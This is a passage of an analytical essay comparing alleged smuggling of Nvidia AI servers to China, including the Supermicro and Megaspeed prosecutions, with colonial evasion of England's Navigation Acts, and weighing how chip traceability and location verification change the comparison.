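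The servers did go to Southeast Asia, so the shipping papers for the next leg could then be accurate. The breach came when the servers left for China or Hong Kong, because re-exporting a controlled server there requires a US licence even if a foreign company owns it. But a customs officer in the third country enforces that country's laws and may have no reason to stop the shipment.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so brokers there can look for customers fairly openly.

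The licence requirement of November 2026 makes false purchase orders harder to use. It covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A sham buyer in one of these countries must now deceive a government licensing officer as well as the manufacturer, pose as a company headquartered in the United States, or move the scheme to another country.

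### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). BIS issued its second chip rule that month.

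Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and press accounts often describe that whole amount as diverted. Prosecutors give a value for diverted servers for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there, but give no total value. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

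Company-1's orders soon became hard to explain because it had nowhere to put so many machines. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, reports that Supermicro's compliance team, responsible for keeping its sales within export law, put holds on shipments and started audits. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could see. Meanwhile, Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

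Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas to show auditors. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at one such inspection in August 2025.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for 19 December. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing the dummies in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

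A replica with the right sticker can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers. To detect the fake, the inspector would have to open the machine, turn it on or get a reply from its chips over a network. The alleged scheme therefore supports the premise in the argument from precedent that false papers can hide where goods are going, but the papers were only enough to get the orders approved. Once people began to check, the conspirators needed thousands of physical props, a warehouse and a cooperative auditor to keep the orders coming. These cost money and created more evidence. The camera footage is some of the strongest evidence that prosecutors have made public.

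Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts. Three match the March charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and the fourth is conspiring to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. The plea leaves very little doubt that there was a conspiracy to send servers to China, but it does not establish how many arrived or what Liaw knew. Sun also has a reason to help prosecutors, since cooperation can shorten a sentence.

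Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its controls. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Someone caught violating the Navigation Acts usually risked losing the ship and its cargo, and could treat that loss as a business expense.

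### Megaspeed and the December 2026 indictment

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out computing capacity. C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks through public records, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). Bloomberg and the *New York Times* have reported that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed's ownership is complicated and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

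Suspicion first centred on a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Bermuda's customs ledgers likewise did not match the records of cargoes that left St Eustatius. Megaspeed's difference of about 50,000 processors could include chips in storage, in transit or at places Nvidia did not visit, so the gap alone does not show that any chip reached China.

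On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case. It added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

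The new allegations include an attempt to get around Supermicro's refusal to sell to Megaspeed, which it blocked as a customer in February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's compliance checks. They allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from the Justice Department's announcement and press reports.

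If the message is genuine and Inquisitr reports it correctly, it is direct evidence that Liaw knew the named buyer was a stand-in, though it does not show whether Supermicro filled the order. It also suggests that a ban on one customer achieves little when that customer can order under another company's name. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025. Prosecutors allege that the following month Liaw texted Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

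Prosecutors describe Megaspeed as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia technology. They have not charged the company, which says its business is lawful. Shao and Chang are fugitives, and Shao is probably in China. Unless they are arrested or surrender, only Liaw can stand trial.

Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different firms, and that Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. The December allegations also connect Megaspeed to Supermicro's servers. But they do not make the 50,000 missing processors part of the Supermicro case, and it would be a mistake to add the two together as proven smuggling.

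Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators the week before the indictment that diversion was hard for the company to control. He said it probably came from leakage through Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia has an interest in this explanation because it earns money from each chip, whoever ends up with it. But the explanation fits the alleged Supermicro route, in which Nvidia would have supplied a server maker that sold to Company-1, and brokers would have found the Chinese buyers. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

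### Houston, Tampa, Los Angeles and Keelung

The other cases involve far fewer chips, but they show different methods of deception. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, including the Supermicro case. The prosecutions have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at an American warehouse stripped Nvidia's markings from the equipment and relabelled it "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. Unlike a sham buyer, which hides the real customer, a false label hides what the goods are. An officer who saw the box would have no obvious reason to check the contents against the list of controlled chips. Epoch AI's list of cases includes 1,776 H100s linked to Hao Global, a Houston company. Epoch AI bases its belief that those chips reached China on a plea deal, so this figure has firmer support than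 most of the others.

The buyer in the Tampa case had no evident use for AI chips. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, supposedly a property business, bought processors bound for China and had never completed a property deal. Epoch AI attributes 400 A100s to the case. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, and the 400 together had about the computing capacity of 126 H100s.

Janford would have been a poor disguise if a seller had looked into what it did. Company-1 could at least claim to run a data centre, and Megaspeed actually had some. More convincing buyers cost more to set up but can place much larger orders before anyone becomes suspicious. Investigators probably find crude disguises more easily, so the known cases may make smuggling look clumsier than it usually is.

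Prosecutors in Los Angeles describe the simplest version, in which shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid because neither destination then required a licence. This is the closest match to the captain who cleared for Nevis, whose papers would also have looked lawful to an official at the port of departure.

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer and much more powerful chip than the H100. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 590 of 1,040 chips. The indictment distinguishes the servers that allegedly reached China from the total in the scheme, while the $2.5 billion figure in the Supermicro case does not clearly separate the two. EconoTimes does not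 report a verdict.

### University purchases and small shipments

Court cases show where chips went after leaving the seller. C4ADS also worked backwards from Chinese buyers, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for a total of $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The chips were part of larger contracts, worth millions of dollars, with suppliers that C4ADS calls "uncredentialed". A university can thus get a few restricted chips along with other equipment without dealing with an American company. The supplier has to find the chips, and Nvidia or the server maker may never learn the university's name.

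The purchase records are good evidence of demand and of who the buyers are, but weaker evidence of the route, because a contract signed in China may not record how the supplier got the chips or when they entered the country. C4ADS writes only that these chips "likely" reached Chinese users through the pathways it describes.

C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in all, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The total is about half of one per cent of what Company-1 allegedly spent.

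C4ADS believes that its figures almost certainly understate the trade, partly because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Its method also misses the kind of smuggling that prosecutors describe in Houston, since a search for Nvidia products would not find a box labelled SANDKYAN. But the 50 shipments suggest that some traders sent restricted chips out of a third country without disguising them, under descriptions that a researcher could still recognise years later. As long as customs officers there were not enforcing American law, an accurate description carried little immediate risk.

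Prosecutors would be less likely to stop the trade by breaking up the largest schemes, because chips also move in small shipments. But buying one server at a time is a slow way to equip a large data centre, and a developer training a leading AI model needs thousands of chips in one place. A company that can plausibly order hundreds of servers at once is therefore far more useful to such a developer than a trader who can get only one.

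### Matching the steps

Most steps in the chip cases have a counterpart in the trade that evaded the Navigation Acts. The middle column describes allegations, except for Sun's admissions and the Houston plea.

| Step | Chip cases | Dutch trade |
|---|---|---|
| False destination | Exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore | Captains cleared for Nevis or St Kitts and sailed to St Eustatius |
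| Intermediary | Company-1 and Janford Realtor posed as the real buyers | New Yorkers posed as organisers of voyages that Dutch partners had planned and paid for |
| Change of packaging or ship | A shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes | Merchants moved goods to English or colonial ships at a Caribbean island |
| Forged paper | Conspirators wrote false end-user records and leases | Merchants used forged certificates and false ship registrations |
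| Lawful business as cover | Megaspeed ran data centres while helping to divert servers | The *Experiment*'s master declared part of the cargo at Falmouth and hid the rest |
| Help from insiders | A Supermicro co-founder pressed its compliance staff | Governors and councillors smuggled, and customs officers took bribes |
| Deceived inspector | Conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers | Crews unloaded at Sandy Hook and entered New York empty |
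| False brand | Warehouse workers applied SANDKYAN labels | None |
| Seller's own checks | Supermicro's compliance team held orders and audited the buyer | None |
| Inspection after delivery | Commerce Department officials visited the buyer's warehouse | None |

Putting a false brand on AI chips has no counterpart in Dutch evasion of the Navigation Acts. Tobacco and sugar had no maker's name or serial number to remove, so a merchant only had to describe them differently.

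In the Navigation Acts, Parliament put obligations on shippers, shipowners and colonial officials, so a Virginia planter did not have to investigate whether the merchant buying his tobacco had a warehouse in London. Supermicro, by contrast, had to investigate its customers, and its staff noticed that something was wrong with Company-1 well before prosecutors brought charges.

Under the Navigation Acts, the state's interest in a cargo largely ended once the shipper produced the landing certificate. American export controls still apply to a server after delivery, so an official can ask to see it months later. The alleged conspirators therefore needed replicas so that Company-1 could show its visitors a full warehouse, whereas a smuggler off New York wanted the customs officer to find an empty hold.

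## Whether evasion defeated the Navigation Acts

Merchants certainly evaded the Navigation Acts, but it is much harder to say whether evasion defeated the Acts. One can argue that it did, because smuggling was chronic, colonial officials would not stop it, and Britain eventually gave up trying to make them. Against this, enough merchants arguably obeyed for England to take much of the carrying trade from the Dutch and for London to overtake Amsterdam.

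The evidence that the Acts failed comes mostly from officials' letters from North America after 1696, while the evidence that they worked comes mostly from shipping at British ports and in the Baltic. Both could be accurate, because the Acts may have worked much better in the Thames than on the coast of New Jersey.

### Officers, governors and courts after 1696

Parliament passed the enforcement law of 1696 largely in response to Edward Randolph, an English official who toured the colonies and blamed illegal trade on corrupt customs officers, uninterested governors, and creeks where crews could load unseen. The law was meant to create an honest customs service, win the cooperation of colonial governments, and set up independent vice-admiralty courts to try smugglers. In *Naturally Cut Out . . . for Unlawful Trade*, the historian Emma Hart (2015) concludes that it mostly failed at all three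 on the North American mainland.

London appointed more officers. By 1721 six officials in South Carolina, including a collector and a man who searched ships, had the job of enforcing the trade laws. But Port Royal, in the same colony, had no customs officers until the 1710s. A petitioner explained that a captain could put in there, claim to have met a storm or sprung a leak, and trade in prohibited goods from Curaçao. In Virginia, collectors lived far from their posts and left the work to deputies who had sworn no oath. In 1711 the governor, Alexander Spotswood, tried to find out whether Virginians were trading with Curaçao, but he found that the customs books gave "no light into the matter".

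The best-known complaint came from the Earl of Bellomont, who arrived as governor of New York in April 1698. Fortescue (1905) prints a version of his letter in *America and West Indies*, a collection of official papers. Bellomont reported that the city's trade was four times its former size, while its customs revenue had fallen by half in ten years. If both figures are right, customs revenue per pound of trade had fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level.

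A few days after landing, Bellomont ordered the collector, Chidley Brooke, to seize goods from the *Fortune*, a ship that could not lawfully trade there. Brooke replied that this was the navy's job and that he had no boat. He delayed for four days, giving the crew time to unload a cargo worth £20,000. The merchants were so used to unlawful trade that the seizures nearly caused a mutiny. Bellomont expected little help from his council because most of its members were merchants and several were breaking the same laws.

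Bellomont was also building a case against his predecessor, Benjamin Fletcher, whom he accused of giving commissions to pirates. The fall in revenue is a poor measure of how much New Yorkers broke the Navigation Acts. According to the letter, New York's own laws imposed the city's customs duties to pay for its government. A merchant who bribed the collector to undercount a lawful cargo from London would have reduced that revenue without trading with the Dutch. The *Fortune* had come from Madagascar with East India goods, some of them probably bought from pirates. Bellomont's figures are therefore good evidence of a corrupt customs house but weaker evidence of Dutch trade.

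The courts were no more reliable. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1698 that appeared to support the new Act but required local juries in illegal trade cases, so a smuggler's neighbours would decide the verdict. In Carolina, the governor and a judge charged ships with breaking the Acts, then let the accused pay to avoid a trial. A naval officer in New York won smuggling cases and sold the forfeited goods for his own profit.

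Few smugglers appear in the eighteenth-century records of the vice-admiralty court at Charleston. Hart takes this as a sign that the court was ineffective. Other evidence from Carolina makes that likely, but a colony with little smuggling would also have had few cases. Officers elsewhere sometimes seized ships. According to British History Online's *America and West Indies*, two customs men told New York's council in November 1700 that they had taken a sloop, the *Bachelor's Delight*, at Oyster Bay on Long Island, and the council ordered it brought to the city for trial.

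The British government never spent enough to change this. Over fourteen years, successive governors of Virginia asked for a small frigate, a sloop or some good boats, and the repeated requests suggest that the government seldom sent any. In 1703 the customs official Robert Quary proposed using the warships that escorted the tobacco fleet, which otherwise lay at anchor all winter, to supervise trade with the West Indies. He promised this would cost the Crown nothing, but the government did not adopt the plan.

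Parliament also blocked a bill in 1702 that would have reduced the independence of the proprietary colonies, which the Crown had granted to private owners such as William Penn. Proprietary colonies still made up more than half the mainland colonies in 1721, when Martin Bladen reported to the king that "illegal trade is not to be prevented in a Proprietary Government". In 1725 the government substantially cut the colonial customs service.

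### Why some colonists obeyed

Hart argues that the 1696 Act failed because it relied on people who had little to gain from enforcing it. A customs officer lived among the merchants he was supposed to search, so doing his job made enemies of his neighbours. In Rhode Island, he also risked being carried off to sea on a ship he had just seized. Colonial assemblies had their own priorities too. In 1718 an official reported that Carolina's assembly had put a 10 per cent duty on British manufactures because its members did not want to tax their own estates. The duty made smuggled goods from Holland and Portugal more attractive, since they escaped it.

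Strict enforcement in one colony could also send trade to another. Virginia's governors complained that merchants were moving to Maryland, where the government tolerated illegal traders. Randolph warned that if Bellomont succeeded in enforcing the Acts in New York, merchants would go to Perth Amboy in New Jersey. Enforcement could thus reduce a colony's trade without reducing total smuggling.

Virginia was the main enforcement success on the mainland. Bladen had no complaints about it, and Quary praised the "extraordinary diligence" of its officials. Its governors were unusually committed, and its leading planters also had a reason to help, because the wartime convoys gave them and their London partners a larger share of the tobacco trade.

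Sugar planters likewise had little reason to smuggle their crop to Amsterdam once the world price had fallen below the protected British one. Britain re-exported about 20 per cent of its sugar in the 1720s and less than 5 per cent in the last quarter of the century, according to Emmer's review of *The Rise of Commercial Empires*. British consumers bought the rest. The duties on foreign sugar, which kept the British price high, probably did more to enforce enumeration than the bonds and courts did.

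These incentives may explain why some historians think smuggling was rare. Hart cites John McCusker and Russell Menard, who hold that smuggled goods made up only "a tiny fraction of all quantities handled" after Parliament passed the Acts. They also hold that smugglers dealing with the Dutch and French Caribbean mostly brought in luxuries. Bulky goods such as tobacco and sugar dominate any count by quantity, while tea and fine cloth took up little room but were worth a great deal. Smuggling could therefore have been a tiny fraction of the tonnage but a much larger share of the value.

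### What England gained

Parliament wanted ships, sailors, customs revenue and the middleman's profits, so the Acts should also be judged by who carried and stored the goods. Morgan concludes that they had "effectively restricted" Dutch commerce in the Atlantic by 1750, when Britain's trade outside Europe was much larger than the Dutch Republic's. He credits the Acts and three wars with driving the Dutch out of much of the carrying trade and keeping Amsterdam from becoming a greater entrepôt than London.

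The fullest case for the Acts concerns trade in northern Europe. Ormrod (2003), in *The Rise of Commercial Empires*, argues that England and the Dutch competed mainly in the North Sea and the Baltic. According to Emmer, Ormrod thinks the Acts effectively protected British shipping and manufacturing as these industries grew. The table below combines figures from Emmer, Morgan and Ormrod.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
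|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of ships leaving British ports | About 40% in the late 1600s | Under 10% in 1750 |
| British share of trade with the Baltic | 6% around 1660 | About 30% a century later |
| Share of re-exported tobacco that went to the Netherlands | One third of England's in 1700 | Over half of Britain's around 1750 |
| Population of London | 400,000 in 1650 | 675,000 in 1750 |
| Population of Amsterdam | 175,000 in 1650 | 210,000 in 1750 |

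The sharp fall in foreign shipping does not directly measure obedience to the Acts, because a foreign ship could lawfully carry away British goods. Adam Smith (1776), in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, explained how a law on imports could reduce foreign ships' share of exports too. A Dutch captain who could not bring a cargo to London had to sail there empty, and the cost of that voyage might make it unprofitable to come and buy. The figure for the late 1600s may also be unusually high, because England was at war with France for most of the 1690s and merchants had good reason to hire neutral ships.

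The tobacco figures are closer to a test of the enumeration rule, which was meant to make Dutch buyers get their Virginia tobacco through England. Much of it did come that way. In the late 1750s the Netherlands took almost twice as much re-exported tobacco from Britain as France did. Similarly, between 60 and 80 per cent of the rice that South Carolina and Georgia sent to Britain went on to Holland and Germany. British merchants and shipowners earned money from this trade even though the final customers lived abroad. According to Ormrod, re-exports of all kinds made up more than a third of the value of English exports by 1772–1774.

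But these figures do not include tobacco that reached Amsterdam without passing through Britain, so they prove that Parliament won a large trade but not that it won nearly all of it. UK Parliament overstates the effect of the 1651 rules when it says they "effectively prevented" the Dutch from taking any part in England's import trades. Dutch ships could still lawfully bring Dutch products, and smugglers later brought in huge quantities of tea from Amsterdam.

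### The missing total

In reports of 1743 and 1748, the official Robert Dinwiddie estimated that British colonies in North America and the West Indies sent £1,115,000 worth of goods a year to Spanish, French and Dutch possessions. Morgan considers such estimates the best informed available, but nobody knows how much of this trade was illegal.

Much of the colonies' trade with the Dutch may have been lawful. New England and New York, for example, had a large legal trade with the Dutch colony of Surinam on the South American coast. They sent it building supplies, household goods and small horses to turn its sugar mills, and brought back molasses and rum. Horses could not survive the Atlantic crossing, so Surinam's planters had to buy them in the Americas. Counting this trade as smuggling would overstate evasion.

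Dinwiddie's figure is not an upper limit on smuggling either. It covers trade with foreign possessions, so it apparently leaves out tobacco shipped straight to Amsterdam and tea shipped straight from Holland. He also gave the same total in both reports, five years apart and with a war in between, so he may have reused the earlier estimate.

Hart accepts that the share of trade that was smuggled cannot be known, and relies instead on the views of the people enforcing the law. This is reasonable, but enforcers such as Randolph and Quary had reason to make smuggling look widespread, because they wanted more boats, men and authority. Governors who wanted London to leave them alone had reason to make it look rare. In 1709 the governor of Carolina claimed that his government was strictly enforcing the Acts "on all occasions", at about the time Port Royal had no customs officers.

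Since total trade between Britain and its colonies grew enormously under the Acts, smuggling and lawful trade could both have increased. According to the University of Wisconsin textbook, American traders evaded many provisions and Britain never paid for effective enforcement, yet British maritime power and prosperity kept growing. That makes it hard to argue that evasion ruined British commerce, but the Acts did not necessarily cause the growth.

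### Other reasons for Dutch decline

The timing of Dutch losses makes them hard to attribute mainly to a law of 1651. Ormrod places the sharpest fall in London's dependence on Amsterdam in the 1720s and 1730s, some seventy years later. Britain was cutting its colonial customs service in those decades, so stricter policing in America can hardly explain the fall. The Acts may have worked slowly, by giving English shipowners a protected market in which to expand, but other causes could also have contributed over those seventy years.

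Naval power was one of them. Between 1689 and 1763, the army and navy nearly always took about two-thirds of British government spending. Merchants need protection in wartime, and Emmer points out that the Dutch could have matched the British navy only by raising taxes that were already high. However, the effects of naval power are hard to separate from those of the Acts, because the Acts were supposed to supply the navy with trained sailors. If they did, some of what historians credit to the navy was an indirect effect of the Acts.

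Britain also had more people and a larger home economy. In 1700 England and Wales had about 5.1 million people and the Dutch Republic had 1.9 million. Between 1680 and 1820 the population of England and Wales grew by 133 per cent, while the Dutch population grew by 8 per cent. London drew much of its food, fuel and manufactured goods from the country around it, while Amsterdam depended far more on handling and finishing other countries' products. Ormrod treats this difference as central. London would probably have outgrown Amsterdam even if Parliament had left Dutch ships alone, though perhaps later and by less.

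The Dutch Republic was poorly organised for a trade war because its cities competed with one another and had considerable power over their own affairs. In a dispute of 1618–1620, Dordrecht seized Rotterdam's wine ships to force them to use its market, and several people died in the fighting that followed. Such rivalries would have made it hard for the Republic to agree on a common response to England's trade laws.

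Dutch investors even helped finance their British rival. They bought British government debt because it paid well and seemed safe, and by the 1780s England had received more than half of the 350 million guilders the Dutch had lent to foreign governments. Some also put money into British commodity trade rather than Dutch trade. The Acts may have made British commerce a better investment, but so did reliable public finances and a strong navy.

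Unger (1992), in *The Tonnage of Europe's Merchant Fleets, 1300-1800*, estimates that by 1780 England had 880,000 tons of merchant shipping, France 730,000 and the Dutch 400,000. France, like England, had overtaken the Dutch, though the English Acts gave French shipowners no special help. But France had its own rules against foreign ships, so its growth cannot show what would have happened without such laws. It does suggest that the Dutch would have struggled to keep their lead against larger countries with navies and closed colonial markets.

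There is also some doubt about how much the Dutch lost in the Atlantic. Oostindie and Roitman describe an older view that Dutch efforts there were a series of disappointments, and newer research that gives the region more economic importance. Smuggling matters to this debate because, as Emmer notes, the illegal trade with Spanish America and the transit trade with the French Caribbean were together worth more than everything the Dutch plantations produced. So a merchant shut out of a colony's lawful trade could still make money from its goods.

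The Acts probably sped up the Dutch loss of business at British ports. Officers there could see which ships arrived, and a large Dutch vessel in the Thames was harder to hide than a few casks on a beach. The evidence that the Acts determined who traded with the mainland colonies is much weaker, except where planters had their own reasons to obey.

### Adam Smith's judgement

Adam Smith, the best-known early advocate of free trade, wrote that the Act of Navigation was "perhaps, the wisest of all the commercial regulations of England". He did not think it made the country richer, because keeping foreign sellers away also kept away buyers, so the English paid more for foreign goods and got less for their own. But he considered defence "of much more importance than opulence". When Parliament passed the Act, the Dutch had the only navy that could threaten England, and Smith thought it wise to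 try to weaken them.

This was a judgement about the Act's purpose more than its results. Smith wrote that the Dutch had been the great carriers of Europe when Parliament passed the Act and still were in 1776. That need not contradict the figures for British ports, since Parliament could stop a Dutch ship from bringing French wine to London but not from carrying Baltic grain to Lisbon.

Petitt's *Adam Smith and the Navigation Acts*, an essay for a libertarian publisher, goes further and argues that Smith probably opposed the Acts altogether. Smith clearly condemned the rules that sent colonial trade through Britain. Petitt also cites a passage in which Smith doubted that the shipping rules had much effect on the early Anglo-Dutch wars, because Parliament had passed them only shortly before. Smith thought that if the Dutch had kept their navy as large relative to their trade as it was in the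 1660s, Britain's naval advantage in 1776 would scarcely have been greater than it was then. On that account, the Dutch lost naval power because they neglected their warships, not because the Acts ruined their merchant fleet.

Petitt is right that Smith praised what the Act "aimed" to do and never clearly said that it worked. But Petitt also reads Smith's remark about the wisest regulation as sarcasm. That reading is less convincing, because Smith gave a serious reason for the remark in the same sentence, and a writer can approve of a defensive measure while doubting how much it achieved.

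### What the record would predict for chips

If the colonial customs service is the better guide, chip controls will do worst where they depend on people who profit from the sale. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro pressed its compliance staff to approve orders. New York's councillors similarly had a stake in the trade they were supposed to police. Tightening the rules in one place would move the business elsewhere, so after the new licence requirement of November 2026, sham buyers would probably appear in countries it does not cover. A drop in prosecutions could mean either that smuggling had declined or that officials had stopped finding it.

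British ports suggest a different outcome, in which smuggling continues but the controls still affect who has the most computing power. Chinese developers would pay more for chips, wait longer and get fewer than they would without the controls. China's share of the world's AI computing would then be a better measure of the controls than the number of smugglers caught. But if the Navigation Acts took decades to have their full effect, the precedent offers limited comfort to BIS. A leading chip becomes outdated within a few years, so a slow control might restrict the wrong generation of technology.

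Even a reliable figure for evasion would mean something different for the Navigation Acts than for chip controls. If 70 of every 100 tobacco cargoes went through England and 30 went straight to Amsterdam, England would have earned duties, freight and commissions on the 70 and lost that income on the 30. The tobacco that reached Amsterdam did England no further harm.

Suppose that for every 100 chips China wants, it gets 30 through smuggling. The United States earns nothing from the 70 it blocks, and its companies lose the sales, so the benefit of the controls depends on what Chinese users can no longer do. A military laboratory that needs only a few chips for a simulation might still get them all, in which case the controls would have failed against it. A company that needs many thousands of chips to train a leading model might have to train a much smaller model instead. At the same rate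 of smuggling, the controls could fail at one purpose and still largely achieve another.

Chip export controls could also have the opposite long-term effect on industry from the Navigation Acts. Parliament gave English shipowners a protected market by keeping Dutch ships out of English trade, but the United States protects Chinese chipmakers when it keeps American chips out of China. Strict enforcement increases that protection, while each smuggled Nvidia chip may take a sale from them.

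## Whether traceable chips and few factories break the comparison

People who hold the third view of the precedent think Dutch smuggling is a poor guide to chip diversion because chips differ too much from tobacco. An advanced AI chip has its own serial number, works for years, and probably came from a single manufacturer in Taiwan. Tobacco from hundreds of Virginia farms could end up in one Amsterdam warehouse, and people smoked it within a year or two.

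Critics of the comparison can accept everything historians report about evasion and still argue that it depended on conditions that need not hold for chips. A customs officer in the 1690s could not tell English sugar from French once both were in casks, or follow a cargo after it left port. He and a few colleagues also had to watch a long coast and many planters. With chips, officials could in principle deal with a few large companies, record every unit they make, and check years later where each one is. A false purchase order would then achieve little, because officials would soon find that the chip was not where the buyer had promised to keep it. That would undermine the third premise of the argument from precedent, that papers can hide the goods' real source or destination.

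Chips travel in large, heavy machines, but this does not weaken the comparison, because tobacco and tea were physical goods too, and smugglers moved them by the shipload. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they simply relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, one of the company's largest products, weighs nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did, "regretfully", believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them.

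### Serial numbers, lifespan and electricity

A serial number is useful only if somebody keeps a record of who should have the chip. Suppose American investigators find an H100 in Shenzhen and read its number. Nvidia can tell them which server maker bought it, and the server maker can name its customer. If that customer sold the server to a reseller in Malaysia, who sold it again, the trail may end there. CNAS therefore proposed that BIS require notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. Without such records, the number may lead investigators only to the server's first buyer, who may have sold it honestly.

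Because a chip lasts for years, officials get more than one chance to check it. Customs officers could not inspect the Bohea tea that reached Philadelphia in 1771 once people had drunk it, whereas a server delivered in 2024 should still be in its declared data centre in 2027. But the chip's owner also gets more chances to divert it. A company can pass an honest inspection in its first year, run short of money in its second, and sell its servers to a Chinese broker in its third.

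Late enforcement also achieves less with durable goods. Suppose smugglers bring 100 chips a year into China and each works for five years. After five years, 500 are in use. If the United States then stopped all smuggling, 400 would still be working a year later. A Dutch tobacco dealer who lost his supply from Virginia would have emptied his warehouse much sooner. So although chips should be easier to trace than tobacco, each chip that gets through undermines the control for longer.

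Chips also need a great deal of electricity, which is probably the most underused difference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks Company-1 bought would have needed about 56 megawatts before cooling, more than 40,000 American homes use on average. A buyer with far less power could not have been running them all. A conspirator could forge a lease fairly easily, but the electricity company's records would also have to match it, unless the inspector never asked for them.

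This test works only in the third country. Once the servers are in China, they run on Chinese electricity, and the government there does not enforce American export law. Nvidia can refuse to repair them or help with their software, which makes a smuggled server more expensive to run. CNAS still found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, so buyers evidently accept the risk.

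The Navigation Acts regulated one object that resembled a chip in all these ways: the ship. A ship had a name, lasted for years, needed a crew and regular repairs, and from 1696 had to be registered under an oath about its owners. Merchants still got around the register by using ships with genuine British papers for Dutch business. An officer could have correctly identified such a ship in a lawful port without knowing whose trade it served.

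A chip's location, like a ship's registration, doesn't reveal who controls it, which is the weakness that "colouring" exploited. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article goes too far in concluding that tracking chips would create more problems than it solves, because a regulator who knows that a chip is in Singapore at least knows that nobody has shipped it to Shenzhen.

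### Timing a chip's reply

Officials could find out roughly where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed this kind of location verification as a way to find missing chips and decide what to investigate. It would work in four steps:

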